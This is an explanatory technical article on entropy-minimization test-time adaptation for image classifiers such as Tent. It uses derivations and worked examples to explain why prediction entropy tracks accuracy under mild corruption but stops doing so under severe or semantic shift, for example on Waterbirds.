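# Why prediction entropy stops tracking accuracy under severe or semantic distribution shift

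## Prediction entropy and adapting a model to unlabelled test data

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled pictures. Once the classifier is in use, it may receive pictures that differ from the training set, for example because of fog, a new hospital scanner, or users uploading drawings instead of photographs. This difference is called a distribution shift, and it usually reduces accuracy.

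Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of the accuracy lost to distribution shift by updating a trained model while it is in use, using unlabelled test data and no training data. The model before any update is the source model, and its accuracy on the shifted data is the source accuracy. The most common method, entropy minimization, changes the model's weights to lower its prediction entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, still describe it as the dominant objective in the field. The method assumes that lower-entropy predictions are more often correct. This relationship holds well on lightly corrupted photographs, but it weakens or even reverses under some other shifts, and adaptation can then make the model worse.

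### From class probabilities to entropy

A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one per class. The network computes a score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. Prediction entropy is the Shannon entropy of the whole list, summed over all C classes:

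H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model classifies pictures as duck, gull or owl. If it gives a picture the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046, or about 0.11. If it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of ln 3 = 1.10, which occurs when all three probabilities are equal. With C classes the maximum is ln C. For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is ln 1000 = 6.91, so an entropy of 1 means nearly total uncertainty for the bird model but fairly high confidence for an ImageNet model.

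The formula doesn't include the true label, so entropy can be computed on unlabelled data. For the same reason, entropy alone can't show whether a prediction is correct. The first prediction above has an entropy of 0.11 whether the picture shows a duck or an owl. Any connection between entropy and accuracy depends on the model and the data.

### Two senses of the entropy–accuracy link

Most of the evidence for that connection comes from artificially damaged photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption algorithms to ImageNet's validation images. These imitate sensor noise, several kinds of blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, changed brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG artefacts. Each corruption has five severity levels, from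 1 (light) to 5 (heavy), which makes 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from two collections of much smaller images, with 10 and 100 classes.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced its adaptation method with two plots on CIFAR-100-C that support different claims. The first shows that predictions with lower entropy are wrong less often. This is a link within a dataset, and it concerns which images the model is likely to have got right. The second shows that stronger corruption raises both the average entropy and the loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training reduces, which takes labels to compute), so average entropy is linked across datasets to how hard a whole batch of data is for the model.

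The link between entropy and accuracy within a dataset and the link across datasets have different uses, and neither implies the other, though people often confuse them. The link within a dataset lets confident predictions stand in for missing labels, while the link across datasets gives a rough measure, also without labels, of how far the data have shifted. A haze that raised every image's entropy by the same amount would raise the average but leave the images in the same order of entropy. Average entropy could also rise with each increase in severity even if the most confident predictions at the highest severity were wrong.

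Entropy minimization lowers entropy on the assumption that accuracy will rise as a result, which a correlation between the two among existing predictions does not guarantee. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on CIFAR-100-C. In most of its 75 conditions, both entropy and loss fell after adaptation, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical ordering. Lowering entropy therefore usually helped, but the size of the drop was a poor guide to how much it helped.

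### Normalization layers

Tent works on a small part of the network, the normalization layers. Inside an image network each layer produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned feature shows up at each place in the picture. A normalization layer keeps these values in a steady range. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learned in training:

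x̄ = (x − μ) / σ,  x′ = γx̄ + β

The types of normalization differ in which values they use to compute μ and σ. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalization, which computes them for each channel over all the images in the current training batch. At test time it switches to fixed values from the training data, so an image's result does not depend on the other images in the batch. Layer normalization computes μ and σ within a single image, over all its channels together. Group normalization also stays within a single image but splits the channels into groups, 32 by default, each with its own μ and σ.

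Estimates of μ and σ are unreliable when the batch is small. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) cut the training batch from 32 images per processor to 2, and the ImageNet error of a batch-normalized network rose from 23.6% to 34.7%. With group normalization, the error stayed at 24.1%. Any method that takes its statistics from the test batch depends on batch size in the same way.

It also suggests a form of adaptation that needs very little compute. Fog lowers contrast and noise adds energy to fine detail, so the stored training values of μ and σ no longer fit the data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes re-estimating them from unlabelled test images, with the training values as a starting point. This method changes no weights and does not minimize entropy, so it is the baseline that entropy minimization needs to improve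 on.

### Tent, step by step

Tent (the name is short for "test entropy") starts from that baseline and adds a learning step. Before the first batch it throws away the stored μ and σ and freezes every weight except the scales γ and shifts β. Then it repeats the following for each batch of test images:

1. Run the batch through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ from this batch.
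2. Output the class probabilities. These are the predictions that count.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average over the batch.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how the average entropy H would change with each γ and β, and move each one a small step in the direction that lowers it: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β, where η is the step size.
5. Go on to the next batch with the updated γ and β.

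On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a step size of 0.00025. Each update comes after the prediction, so a batch benefits only from the batches before it. The loop runs for as long as data arrive. An offline version adapts on the test set before predicting.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the weights. The method updates only these, partly for speed and partly because a large change to the weights could wipe out what the network learned, and the method has no other trace of the training data. In Wang and colleagues' trials, updating all the weights never improved on the source model. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested a related method that trains the model on its own predicted labels. Updating every weight of a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, helped, but less than updating the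 scales and shifts alone.

The batch also matters because the entropy of a single image's prediction can be minimized trivially, by giving all the probability to whichever class is already ahead. Tent uses the same γ and β for all images in the batch, so the update cannot sharpen each prediction separately. This protection is partial because the objective does not rule out a setting of γ and β that gives every image the same confident answer. In this failure, called collapse, the model assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes, regardless of their content.

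### What Tent achieved

Tent reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, averaged over corruptions and severity levels. Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone gave 49.9%, and the best specially trained robust model of the time had an error of 50.2%. Tent's result was a record in 2020 but no longer is, though *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still presents later entropy-based methods largely as ways to make Tent more reliable and stable.

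Papers report ImageNet-C results in two easily confused units. Wang and colleagues use plain error, the share of images the model gets wrong. Many other papers use mean corruption error, which divides the model's total error over the five severity levels of each corruption by the same total for AlexNet (an image network from 2012), then averages the ratios over the 15 corruptions. The resulting percentage is relative to AlexNet's error and is not the share of images misclassified. In this unit, Rusak and colleagues list a ResNet-50 at 76.7% without adaptation, 62.2% with re-estimated statistics, 53.5% with Tent and 51.6% with entropy minimization after more careful tuning.

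How much of the gain belongs to the entropy step? Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reran the comparison on CIFAR-10-C with 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions. Their accuracies, averaged over the 15 corruptions, were:

| Severity level | Source model (%) | Re-estimated statistics (%) | Tent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
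| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

At level 5, the fresh statistics add 23 points and the entropy step adds less than 2. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, the entropy step adds more, about 6 points in Wang and colleagues' figures. In both cases, comparing Tent with the unadapted model overstates the effect of entropy minimization, because much of the gain comes from the fresh statistics.

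Tent already had mixed results outside the corruption sets in 2020. It gave no improvement on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it raised the error when adapting a model trained on handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

### Mild, severe and semantic shift

Under a mild shift, a photograph of a duck on a pond might have a thin haze over it, but the duck is still easy to see, and the source model classifies most such images correctly. Under a severe shift, thick fog leaves only a faint outline of the duck, and the source model is wrong on a large share of the data. In both cases, the camera or the weather has degraded the image, but its content is unchanged.

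The severity level is only a rough guide to which of these applies. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog tends to hide an object's class more than a change in brightness does. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of image representations, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the target. The same corrupted image can also be a severe shift for one model and a mild one for another. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, the unadapted ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, while a far larger network trained with 300 million extra images had 28.3%.

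A model that learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water may well misclassify a clean, sharp photograph of the duck standing in a wood. This is a semantic shift, a change in the content of the data or in which features indicate the class. The term covers reversed cues, changed style and unseen classes.

The duck in the wood is a case of reversed cues. The bird and its label are unchanged, but a background that went with one label in training now goes with another. Researchers study this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combines two classes of bird with two kinds of background. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses it to test whether low entropy can be trusted when the background is misleading.

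A pencil sketch of the duck changes the image's style, keeping the outline but losing the colour and texture of a photograph. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 such renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, in forms such as cartoons, embroidery and graffiti. Rusak and colleagues added ImageNet-D, which is divided into clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches and photographs to show which styles a method works on.

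Test data may contain unseen classes, such as a photograph of a tractor given to a model trained only on birds. No answer on the model's list is right, so the best output is an uncertain prediction, which lets the system reject the image. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) set up this situation by mixing corrupted pictures of house numbers into the test data of a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has no digit classes. Lowering entropy on every input is wrong for such a mixture because it pushes the unknown images towards overconfident predictions of known classes, as *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes.

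Papers use the term "semantic shift" inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues reserve it for unseen classes and count changes of style, along with snow and fog, as "covariate shift", a change in the inputs that leaves the task the same. A finding that entropy minimization fails under semantic shift may therefore concern misleading backgrounds in one paper and unknown objects in another, and a remedy for the first may not help with the second.

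## Why entropy minimization works under mild corruption

The last layer of an image classifier does not receive the picture itself. It receives a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50, that the earlier layers have computed from the picture. These numbers are the picture's features, and researchers treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space of that many dimensions. For each class k the last layer stores a weight vector w_k of the same length, and it computes the score of that class from the feature vector h:

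z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here b_k is a constant, and papers usually call these scores logits. Pictures whose points lie close together get similar logits, so the arrangement of the points determines which pictures the model confuses. The arrangement also explains why the confused pictures tend to have high entropy under a mild corruption.

### Class clusters and the boundaries between them

During training, the points for one class gather into a cluster, and the cluster settles around that class's weight vector. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, followed this for individual pictures. They rescaled h and w_k to length 1 and measured the distance d_k between them. In terms of this distance the logit is

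z_k = |h| |w_k| (1 − d_k²/2) + b_k

so for vectors of a given length, a shorter distance means a higher logit. In networks of several designs, trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the distance from a picture's features to the weight vector of its own class kept shrinking towards zero. The weight vectors are dependable landmarks in this space. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *STAG*, fed the weight vectors to the last layer as if they were the features of pictures. In three ImageNet networks with different kinds of normalization, every vector came out as its own class.

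A decision boundary separates two neighbouring clusters. It is the set of points where the two classes have equal logits. An image on the boundary gets the same probability for both classes, so its entropy is high. As an image moves away from the boundary into one cluster, one class becomes more probable than the other and the entropy falls.

A corruption displaces the points. To see what a mild displacement does, suppose there are only ducks and gulls, equally common, and that a single feature separates them. Ducks centre on +2, gulls on −2, and the boundary is at 0. A little noise in the pictures scatters each cluster around its centre with a standard deviation s. A picture at a position x to the right of the boundary gets the label "duck", and the probability that it really shows a duck is

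1 / (1 + exp(−4x/s²))

With s = 1, the model is right on 97.7% of all pictures. Pictures at x = 0.5, near the boundary, are ducks 88% of the time, and those at x = 2 almost always are. If heavier noise raises s to 2, overall accuracy drops to 84%, and the share of ducks falls to 62% at x = 0.5 and 88% at x = 2. The model is now less accurate at every position, but its accuracy still rises and its entropy still falls with distance from the boundary. Entropy tracks accuracy within a dataset because noise that moves a picture close to the boundary makes an error more likely and also puts the picture where entropy is high.

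This works only because the corruption moves points randomly and over distances that are short compared with the gap between clusters. If it had moved the whole gull cluster to +1, the gulls would be well inside the duck region, and the model would label them ducks with low entropy. Nielen and colleagues found clusters merging this way in medical images.

Chen and colleagues measured how corruption moves pictures relative to the network's class weight vectors, using Gaussian noise and snow from ImageNet-C. Misclassified pictures had moved away from the weight vector of their true class and towards that of another. They were also further from the wrong class's vector than correctly classified pictures were from the right one. This fits the toy example, since it means that misclassified pictures belong less clearly to their predicted class, on average, than correctly classified ones do. But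 as severity increased, the misclassified pictures moved further from the true class relative to the wrong one. Strong corruption therefore produces errors that are no longer near the boundary, and entropy becomes less reliable for detecting them.

### Keeping the boundary out of crowded regions

The idea of learning from this arrangement predates deep image networks. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio considered training a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They started from the result that unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels unless one assumes some relation between where the examples lie and their labels.

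They assumed that the classes overlap little. Earlier theory gave them a reason, since for mixtures of two classes it had shown that unlabelled examples become less informative as the overlap grows. If the classes do form separate clumps, then a boundary that cuts through a clump is in the wrong place, and it also gives many examples a high entropy. Moving the boundary into the sparse region between clumps lowers the entropy and fixes the mistake at the same time. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore trained the classifier to maximize

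(log-likelihood of the known labels) − λ × (entropy on the unlabelled examples)

where λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. On artificial data with two classes in 50 dimensions, averaged over 75 set-ups, this gave an error of 14.1%. Ignoring the unlabelled examples gave 14.9%, and having every label gave 10.4%. The unlabelled examples helped mostly where the classes were well separated, as the theory predicted.

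They also built a case in which the assumption is false. The data still formed two clusters, but the correct boundary ran through the middle of each. Entropy minimization did no harm there because they chose λ by checking candidate values against labelled examples, which led them to a value close to zero. Tent has no labelled examples to check against. It drops the likelihood term and keeps only the entropy, so it cannot detect when the clusters don't match the classes.

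Later work on training with few labels found two more gaps in the argument. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that a flexible network can reach low entropy without moving its boundary to a sparse region, by bending the boundary around a few individual points. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (2018), entropy minimization early in training, before clusters exist, can push each example further to whichever side of the boundary it happened to start on.

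Both problems are milder in test-time adaptation. The clusters already exist when adaptation begins, and a method that changes under 1% of the weights has less freedom to bend a boundary around single points. Grandvalet and Bengio moved the boundary away from dense groups of points. Tent instead freezes the last layer, which fixes the boundaries in feature space, and adjusts the scales and shifts in the normalization layers to move the points away from them. Either way, a hazy picture can end up on the other side of the boundary.

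### The entropy gradient

How a single update moves a prediction follows from the derivative of H with respect to each logit. The softmax function has the derivative

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j (δ_jk − p_k)

where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Each term of H = −Σ p_j ln p_j changes with p_j at the rate −(ln p_j + 1). Multiplying the two and summing over j gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (ln p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (ln p_j + 1)

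The last sum equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p_j ln p_j is −H. The ones cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (ln p_k + H)

Shin and colleagues use the same formula for the predicted class. A gradient descent step on the entropy changes logit k in proportion to p_k (ln p_k + H).

For example, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.898. The table compares the step that lowers this entropy with the step that ordinary training would take given the label. The ordinary training step is 1 − p_k for the correct class and −p_k for the others.

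| Class | Probability | Entropy step | Labelled step, if A is correct | Labelled step, if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.232 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.092 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.140 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If A is correct, the entropy step is a weaker version of the labelled step and moves each class in the same direction. If B is correct, the entropy step raises A and lowers B when it should do the reverse. One full-size entropy step changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08 and the entropy to 0.81, whatever the picture shows.

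In general, a logit rises when ln p_k is greater than −H, that is, when p_k exceeds exp(−H), which is 0.407 in the example. Because −H is a weighted average of the values ln p_k, the largest of them can't fall below it. The top class's logit therefore rises, and by more than any other, unless all the classes are tied. This means entropy minimization can never change the predicted class when it acts directly on the logits.

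*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes a symmetry in the two-class case. Entropy depends on the size of the difference between the two logits, not its sign, so two equally confident models that give opposite answers have the same entropy.

With many classes, the step can also raise the logit of the second most probable class. An ImageNet prediction with an entropy of 2.84 has a threshold of exp(−2.84), or about 0.058, so the step raises the logit of every class whose probability is above that. The most probable class gets the largest increase. If the correct class is second or third, its logit still rises relative to those of most other classes, even though the prediction is wrong.

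The step is largest at intermediate confidence. The gradient is zero at the uniform prediction, because every ln p_k equals −H. It is also zero at a completely certain prediction, because ln 1 and H are both 0 for the winning class and p_k is 0 for the others. In the two-class case, the gradient peaks when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82, where its magnitude on that class's logit is 0.22. The magnitude falls to 0.05 at a probability of 0.99 and to 0.007 at 0.999.

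Under entropy minimization, the predictions that the model is surest of contribute almost nothing to the update. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) pointed this out soon after Tent appeared. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call it "reward collapse" and consider it a defect, because the surest predictions should be the most reliable ones to learn from. It also fits poorly with the usual explanation of why Tent works. If confident predictions act as substitute labels, one would expect them to drive the learning.

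### How a wrong prediction can be corrected

Tent raises accuracy, so it must turn more wrong predictions into right ones than the reverse. Strengthening the model's existing answer for each image should, on its own, only entrench the wrong answers. Tent can still correct them because all images share the scale and shift parameters it changes, so an update driven by one image also affects the predictions for others.

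Write J_i for the table of derivatives of picture i's logits with respect to the shared weights, and g_j for the step that picture j calls for on its own logits. After a small update on a batch of B pictures with step size η, the logits of picture i change by approximately

Δz_i = (η/B) Σ_j J_i J_jᵀ g_j

The product J_i J_jᵀ measures how similarly the outputs for the two pictures respond to changes in the shared weights. It is large for pictures that activate the same features in the same way. Only the j = i term of the sum comes from picture i itself.

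The other terms can outweigh a misclassified picture's own entropy gradient. For example, a hazy duck has a gull logit 0.5 higher than its duck logit, so the model classifies it as a gull. Its own gradient widens this difference with a strength of 0.12. The batch also contains three similar hazy ducks that the model classifies correctly, each with the duck logit ahead by 1.5, and each pushes towards duck with a strength of 0.22. If half of each push carries over to the misclassified picture, the three contribute 0.34 in total, and the net movement is 0.22 towards duck. After enough such steps, the prediction flips. If the labels were reversed, the same arithmetic would make a correctly classified picture misclassified, because the direction of the net movement depends on which answer prevails among similar pictures.

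Nielen and colleagues describe the process the same way. Nearby points get similar gradients, so entropy minimization tightens groups of images with similar predictions rather than correcting each image separately.

An experiment in the original Tent study supports this account. Wang and colleagues adapted the model on one set of corrupted images and measured its error on another. On CIFAR-100-C the error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when they adapted on the test images themselves. The improvement came from the larger adaptation set, since the errors differed by less than 0.1 points when they cut that set to the size of the test set. An image's own contribution to the update therefore has almost no effect on whether the adapted model classifies it correctly. The model learns a general adjustment to the corruption, which it can learn from other images with the same corruption.

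### Adapting only on misclassified pictures

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much the correct predictions in a group contribute to adaptation by removing them. They split the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity level 3 into an adaptation set and a holdout set, then made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set. The first left out every image that the model initially classified correctly. The others left out every image whose true label was among the model's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses. The researchers then ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and checked accuracy on the holdout set every ten steps.

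| Pictures used for adaptation | Accuracy gain on the holdout set (points) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.38 |
| Only those the model initially got wrong | 10.50 |
| Only those whose true label was outside the top 10 guesses | 7.88 |

When Press and colleagues removed every picture that the model initially classified correctly, Tent kept 85% of its gain. The removed pictures were 45% of the data, and the model was more certain about them, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set. The remaining pictures therefore averaged about 3.65, more than half of the 6.91 maximum for 1,000 classes. In a parallel experiment, they removed pictures by entropy instead of correctness and could discard many low-entropy pictures with barely any loss.

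Adapting only on images whose true label wasn't among the model's top ten guesses still produced 64% of the gain. This top-10 result is the harder one to explain, because such mistakes are usually worse than confusing two similar classes. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, including well over a hundred dog breeds, and a model that mistakes one terrier for another still has most of the relevant features right, so sharpening that prediction could plausibly help.

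The result is consistent with entropy minimization making a general adjustment for the noise. All these images share the same type of noise, which disturbs their features in a similar way whether or not the model classifies them correctly. An update that pulls noisy features into tighter clusters can undo part of the disturbance even if a cluster gets the wrong label, and the adjustment also affects the held-out images because the same weights process them. Press and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, so it remains an interpretation.

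Correct predictions may still contribute to the gain, which falls by 4.5 points without the top-10 pictures. Some of that drop may come from the adaptation set being smaller and less varied, and the exclusion tests cover only one type of corruption at medium severity. There is also no agreement on which pictures matter most, since *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that low-entropy pictures contribute more and that very high-entropy ones can do harm.

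### Two phases of adaptation

Press and colleagues then studied how the features change over much longer runs, letting Tent adapt a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two other collections of corrupted ImageNet images. In nearly every case accuracy first rose and later fell, and the turning point came at a different step for each dataset. They compared two measurements between the rising and falling phases.

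The Silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. The k-means algorithm first sorts the feature points into k groups without using labels. Each point then gets the value (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

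The other measurement, which Press and colleagues call Shift distance, is how far the groups are from where they should be. They averaged the feature vectors of each class on clean ImageNet validation pictures, as a stand-in for the training data. They then paired these averages with the centres of the k-means groups to minimize the total distance, and took the mean distance over the pairs. Because many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart, they used 16 broad categories that cover about a fifth of the pictures.

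The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so adaptation kept tightening the clusters both while accuracy was rising in the first phase and while it was falling in the second. In the first phase, datasets whose score rose more also gained more accuracy (correlation 0.70), while shift distance hardly changed and sometimes shrank. In the second phase, shift distance grew substantially, and the more it grew, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79).

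Tight clusters help accuracy only while they stay near the positions the last layer learned to recognize. That layer is frozen, so it can't adjust if they drift. If a compact cluster of duck images moves into the gull region, the model misclassifies every one with high confidence. Entropy is low in either position, so minimizing it doesn't hold the cluster in place.

Press and colleagues explain the two phases by comparing Tent to expectation–maximization, a classic clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and re-fitting the clusters to those points. Tent's forward pass corresponds to the assignment, and its weight update corresponds to the re-fitting. The first rounds go well because the trained model provides a good starting position. One important difference is that each Tent update also moves the points, which stay fixed in ordinary clustering, so errors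 can build up from one round to the next.

In a small simulation where the points could move, they gathered around the correct cluster centres when those centres started in the right places. When the centres started slightly off, the groups looked good at first but then settled into arrangements that mixed points from different classes.

These findings are correlations across datasets, so drift might not be the whole cause of the accuracy loss. Accuracy doesn't always decline, either. Press and colleagues call CIFAR-10 an outlier because Tent's accuracy there did not degrade even after 100 million images. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, adaptation changed the predicted class of only zero to five images per set on average, too few for their method of estimating a model's accuracy from such changes to work. An adaptation method that looks stable on CIFAR-10 may therefore never have been tested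 in the second phase.

### What is left of the original explanation

The original explanation is that confident predictions can substitute for labels, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* still presents it as the standard one. This explanation is at best incomplete, because most of the gain from entropy minimization remains when the confident and correct predictions are removed.

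A better account is that the entropy–accuracy link and Tent's success both arise when a corruption scatters the points but leaves the clusters roughly where they were. Errors then concentrate near the boundaries, which produces the link. Pulling each cluster together moves stray points back to the side they came from, which raises accuracy. On this account, the link is a sign that the clusters are still roughly in place, but it isn't what makes adaptation work.

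Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy CIFAR-100 images with those of the clean originals. Re-estimating the normalization statistics brought the noisy features closer to the clean ones, but Tent moved them away again, towards the features of a model that had adapted with the true labels. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Tent just restores the features the image would have had without the noise. The result is still compatible with a small Shift distance, which compares the centres of whole clusters and gives little information about how the features vary within them.

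This account also explains the weak rank correlation (0.22) that Wang and colleagues found between changes in entropy and changes in loss. Tightening a cluster lowers entropy by moving points away from the decision boundaries, whether or not they are on the correct side. Someone running Tent without labels therefore can't take a falling entropy curve as evidence that the adaptation is going well.

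Tent also doesn't help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets that repeat the original data collection, which fits this explanation. Models make more errors on these sets than on the originals, but the images are clean. No noise or haze affects them all in a similar way, so there may be no general adjustment for the shared weights to learn. Wang and colleagues say only that the shifts are natural and unknown, and nobody has shown that the lack of a common change is why Tent doesn't help.

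The digit results in "Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" come close to a controlled comparison because they use the same two kinds of image in both directions. A model trained on photographed house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced it to 10.0%. A model trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. Before adaptation, more than four in five images were on the correct side of the decision boundary in the first case, but fewer than one in three were in the second.

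## Why a model can be confidently wrong under semantic shift

An image can fall far inside the wrong class region even without noise or blur. Entropy depends only on the logits, which are produced by weights learned in training. It therefore measures how strongly the image's features favour one class, based on which features occurred with that class in the training data. Entropy stays low even if one of those features no longer occurs with that class.

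Corruption such as thick haze weakens most of the evidence in an image at once, so the errors it causes tend to have high entropy. Under semantic shift, the evidence can stay clear while much of it points to the wrong class, as in a sharp photograph of a landbird in front of a lake.

### Reversed cues on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset places birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background. In the test set, the background is unrelated to the class. The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that a ResNet-50 classified 83.2% of images correctly on average, but only 64.9% in its worst group.

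The researchers divided that worst group into quarters by entropy. The quarter with the lowest entropy was the least accurate, so low entropy was not a sign of a correct prediction in this group.

They also scored entropy with a risk–coverage curve, which tracks the error rate as pictures are added from most to least confident. The area under the curve is the average of those error rates. A random order would give roughly the group's overall error rate, 35% for the unadapted model. Ordering by entropy gave 56%, worse than random in this group. Scores that measure whether a prediction depends on the bird's shape gave areas as low as 14%.

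The researchers used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over the parts of a picture that contributed most to the predicted class, to compare correct and incorrect predictions that all had extremely low entropy. The highlighted areas were mainly on the bird in the correct predictions and more on the background in the incorrect ones. These few examples are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the entropy result.

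A model like this does badly on images where the bird and the background point to different classes. When the background cue is strong, the model makes a confident error. When the cue is faint, the model can classify the bird correctly from its shape, but the background still lowers its confidence, so its correct predictions are less confident than its errors.

This reversal occurs in one of the four groups. Where the bird and the background match, confident predictions are mostly right, so entropy may still track accuracy over the whole test set. Someone who checks only the full set could miss the reversal.

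### When a low-entropy picture harms adaptation

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* also gives a condition (Proposition 1) under which learning from a picture x does harm. It assumes two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a linear model with a single logit a = θ · v(x), where v(x) lists the picture's underlying factors, such as shape and background, and θ holds their weights. The probability of class +1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), and the predicted label ŷ is the sign of a.

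The condition follows in three steps:

1. An entropy step on picture x changes the weights by Δθ = C ŷ v(x). C is a positive number that depends on the step size and the model's confidence.
2. The new weights change the logit of any other picture x′ by C ŷ v(x) · v(x′). The product v(x) · v(x′) does the job that J_i J_jᵀ does in a deep network, measuring how far one picture's update carries over to another.
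3. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average factors of the two classes in the test data. The gap between the classes' average logits then changes by C ŷ v(x) · (m₊ − m₋).

A picture is harmful if it shrinks this gap, which happens when

ŷ v(x) · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

Whether the condition holds depends on which factors the picture contains and how those factors relate to the classes at test time. The true label of x doesn't appear in the condition, and the prediction's entropy matters only through the effect of confidence on the size of C.

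The paper sorts the factors by their correlation with the label. Some, such as shape, correlate positively with it in both training and test data, while others, such as background, do so only in training. (The remaining factors have a zero or negative correlation in training, so they tend to be weak in a picture that the model confidently assigns to class +1.) Shape adds a positive amount to the sum in the condition, and a reversed background adds a negative one. When the background outweighs the shape, the picture is harmful no matter how low its entropy is.

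### A worked example with two features

Suppose the model has learned a weight of 1 for shape and 3 for background, and that +1 means "waterbird". Each factor here runs from −1 (typical of landbirds in training) to 1 (typical of waterbirds). The paper's factors run from 0 to 1, but the derivation doesn't need that range.

A landbird on water has the features (−0.5, 0.8). Its logit is 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.8 = 1.9, which gives a probability of 0.87 for "waterbird". The prediction is wrong, and its entropy is 0.39, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

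Suppose also that the backgrounds are fully reversed at test time, so that the average waterbird has the features (0.5, −0.8) and the average landbird (−0.5, 0.8). The difference m₊ − m₋ is then (1.0, −1.6), and the condition gives

(−0.5 × 1.0) + (0.8 × −1.6) = −1.78

Minimizing entropy on this picture harms the model. With a step size of 1, C is 0.215, and the entropy step changes the weights from (1, 3) to about (0.89, 3.17), so the model relies less on shape and more on background. Its probability for "waterbird" rises to 0.89, and the entropy falls to 0.35. The average waterbird's logit was already 3.8 below the average landbird's, and this step widens the gap to 4.2.

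Here is the same calculation for two more pictures:

| Picture | Shape, background | Prediction | Entropy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | −0.5, 0.8 | Waterbird (wrong) | 0.39 | −1.78 (harmful) |
| Waterbird on water | 0.5, 0.8 | Waterbird (right) | 0.20 | −0.78 (harmful) |
| Waterbird on a nearly neutral background | 0.9, 0.1 | Waterbird (right) | 0.54 | +0.74 (helpful) |

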